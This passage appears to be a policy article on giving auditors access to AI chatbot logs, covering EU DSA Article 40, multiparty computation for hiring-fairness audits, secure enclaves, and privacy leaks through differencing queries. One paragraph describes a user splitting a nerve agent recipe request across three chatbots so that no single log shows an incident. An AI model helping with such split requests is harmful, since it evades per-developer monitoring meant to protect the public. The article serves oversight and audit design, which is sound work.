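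Article 40 has no category for chatbots, so it covers one only if the Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine, or perhaps if it is part of a service with that status. Many auditors, including ordinary auditing firms, wouldn't qualify for access either. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says that applicants must belong to a research organization and be independent of commercial interests.

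Chatbot logs are full of information about health, religion and sex, which European data protection law normally forbids organizations to process. Article 40 gives platforms a legal basis for sharing such data with vetted researchers, but a developer outside its scope would need a different legal basis to share its log voluntarily.

### Splitting the data between two organizations

In some audits, the company shouldn't see the sensitive data either. To check hiring software for discrimination, an auditor may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disability, but an EU employer can rarely rely on their consent to collect it, because applicants may feel they can't refuse. Secure multiparty computation lets two organizations calculate a result from data that neither can read alone. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind designed for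 recruitment.

An applicant tells an independent third party their ethnicity, which the third party converts to a number, such as 3. The third party then draws a random number, such as 5,812, and adds the two. It sends the sum, 5,815, to the employer, keeps −5,812, and deletes the original answer. Neither number reveals the applicant's ethnicity on its own, but they add up to 3. The two organizations' computers can then work out how many applicants from each group were successful, without revealing any applicant's group to either organization.

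| | Employer | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's ethnicity | Hidden | Receives it, then deletes it |
| Whether the applicant answered | Hidden | Visible |
| Scores and hiring decisions | Visible | Hidden |

To hide who answered, the third party creates a dummy value for each person who didn't. Applicants have to trust it to delete the originals and never to combine its numbers with the employer's. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) lists finding a trusted third party among the main practical difficulties.

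He and colleagues ran the system on real data from the job site InfoJobs. It processed about 1.78 million applications to 8,429 job offers in roughly 46 minutes. This followed about five months' work by a data scientist, with help from colleagues. The test showed that the calculation is practical, but it hid nothing from InfoJobs, which played the third party itself and already had the only personal attributes used, age and gender.

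The results contain no deliberate noise, which makes them more accurate for small groups but can also expose individuals. Suppose a company hires one of ten applicants, and the system reports a 100% success rate for disabled applicants. The employer now knows that its new employee is disabled. Multiparty computation protects only the input data, so a system like this still needs noise or a minimum group size to keep the results from revealing personal information.

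The method would hide little in a chatbot log, since the developer already has the conversations. It could be more useful for comparing records across several developers. Someone might ask each of three chatbots for a third of a nerve agent recipe, so that no single log contains an incident. If the three companies had a common identifier for users, such as a phone number, they could count the people who appear on all three of their lists of suspicious users without showing one another the lists.

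### How much should auditors see?

The best-known case for deep access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), which argues that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings, training data and documentation as well as send it prompts. It also suggests technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. The paper is mainly about models, but its argument is at least as strong for logs, because an auditor who reads them can distinguish a novelist asking about poisons from someone planning to use one, and can notice dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

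Later work has concentrated on making such access safe. Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) said that enclave methods needed to become much more efficient before they could handle frontier models. The Gemini test partly addresses this concern, though it used a small model on one chip. Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need clusters of connected enclaves, and say that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

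The main weakness of a secure environment is the people it relies on. Neither an enclave nor a supervised facility can stop reviewers from remembering what they read. Checking the results is also difficult. An auditor could ask how many users discussed depression last week, and then ask again excluding accounts opened at 9:14 on 3 March. Both questions look harmless, but if only one account was opened at that time, subtracting the answers would reveal whether its owner discussed depression. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak automatically, while a human checker has to spot it. A checker who refused to release any count below ten would prevent many leaks, but would also stop the auditor from reporting a single incident. The rules therefore need to let auditors report findings confidentially to the regulator when the counts are too small to publish.

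Having people read flagged conversations is also expensive. If software wrongly flags one in 10,000 conversations for one kind of harm, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 365,000 false flags a year. Reading them at two minutes each would take about seven full-time staff. Checking for 1,000 kinds of harm with equally accurate software could take 7,000. They would read hundreds of millions of innocent conversations a year, which is hard to defend as a privacy measure. This kind of access makes more sense for a short list of extreme harms, or after other evidence has pointed to a problem.

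Even unlimited access to the log won't reveal incidents that the developer has already removed. An enclave's signed report shows which software ran, but not whether the data was complete. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs and swapped models as something future versions could add. Auditors on site have an advantage because they could compare the log with backups and billing records or question the engineers who maintain it.

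Companies are unlikely to let auditors examine raw records unless the law requires it, and even government testers can't count on access to the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute, its partner in the 2024 enclave test, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.
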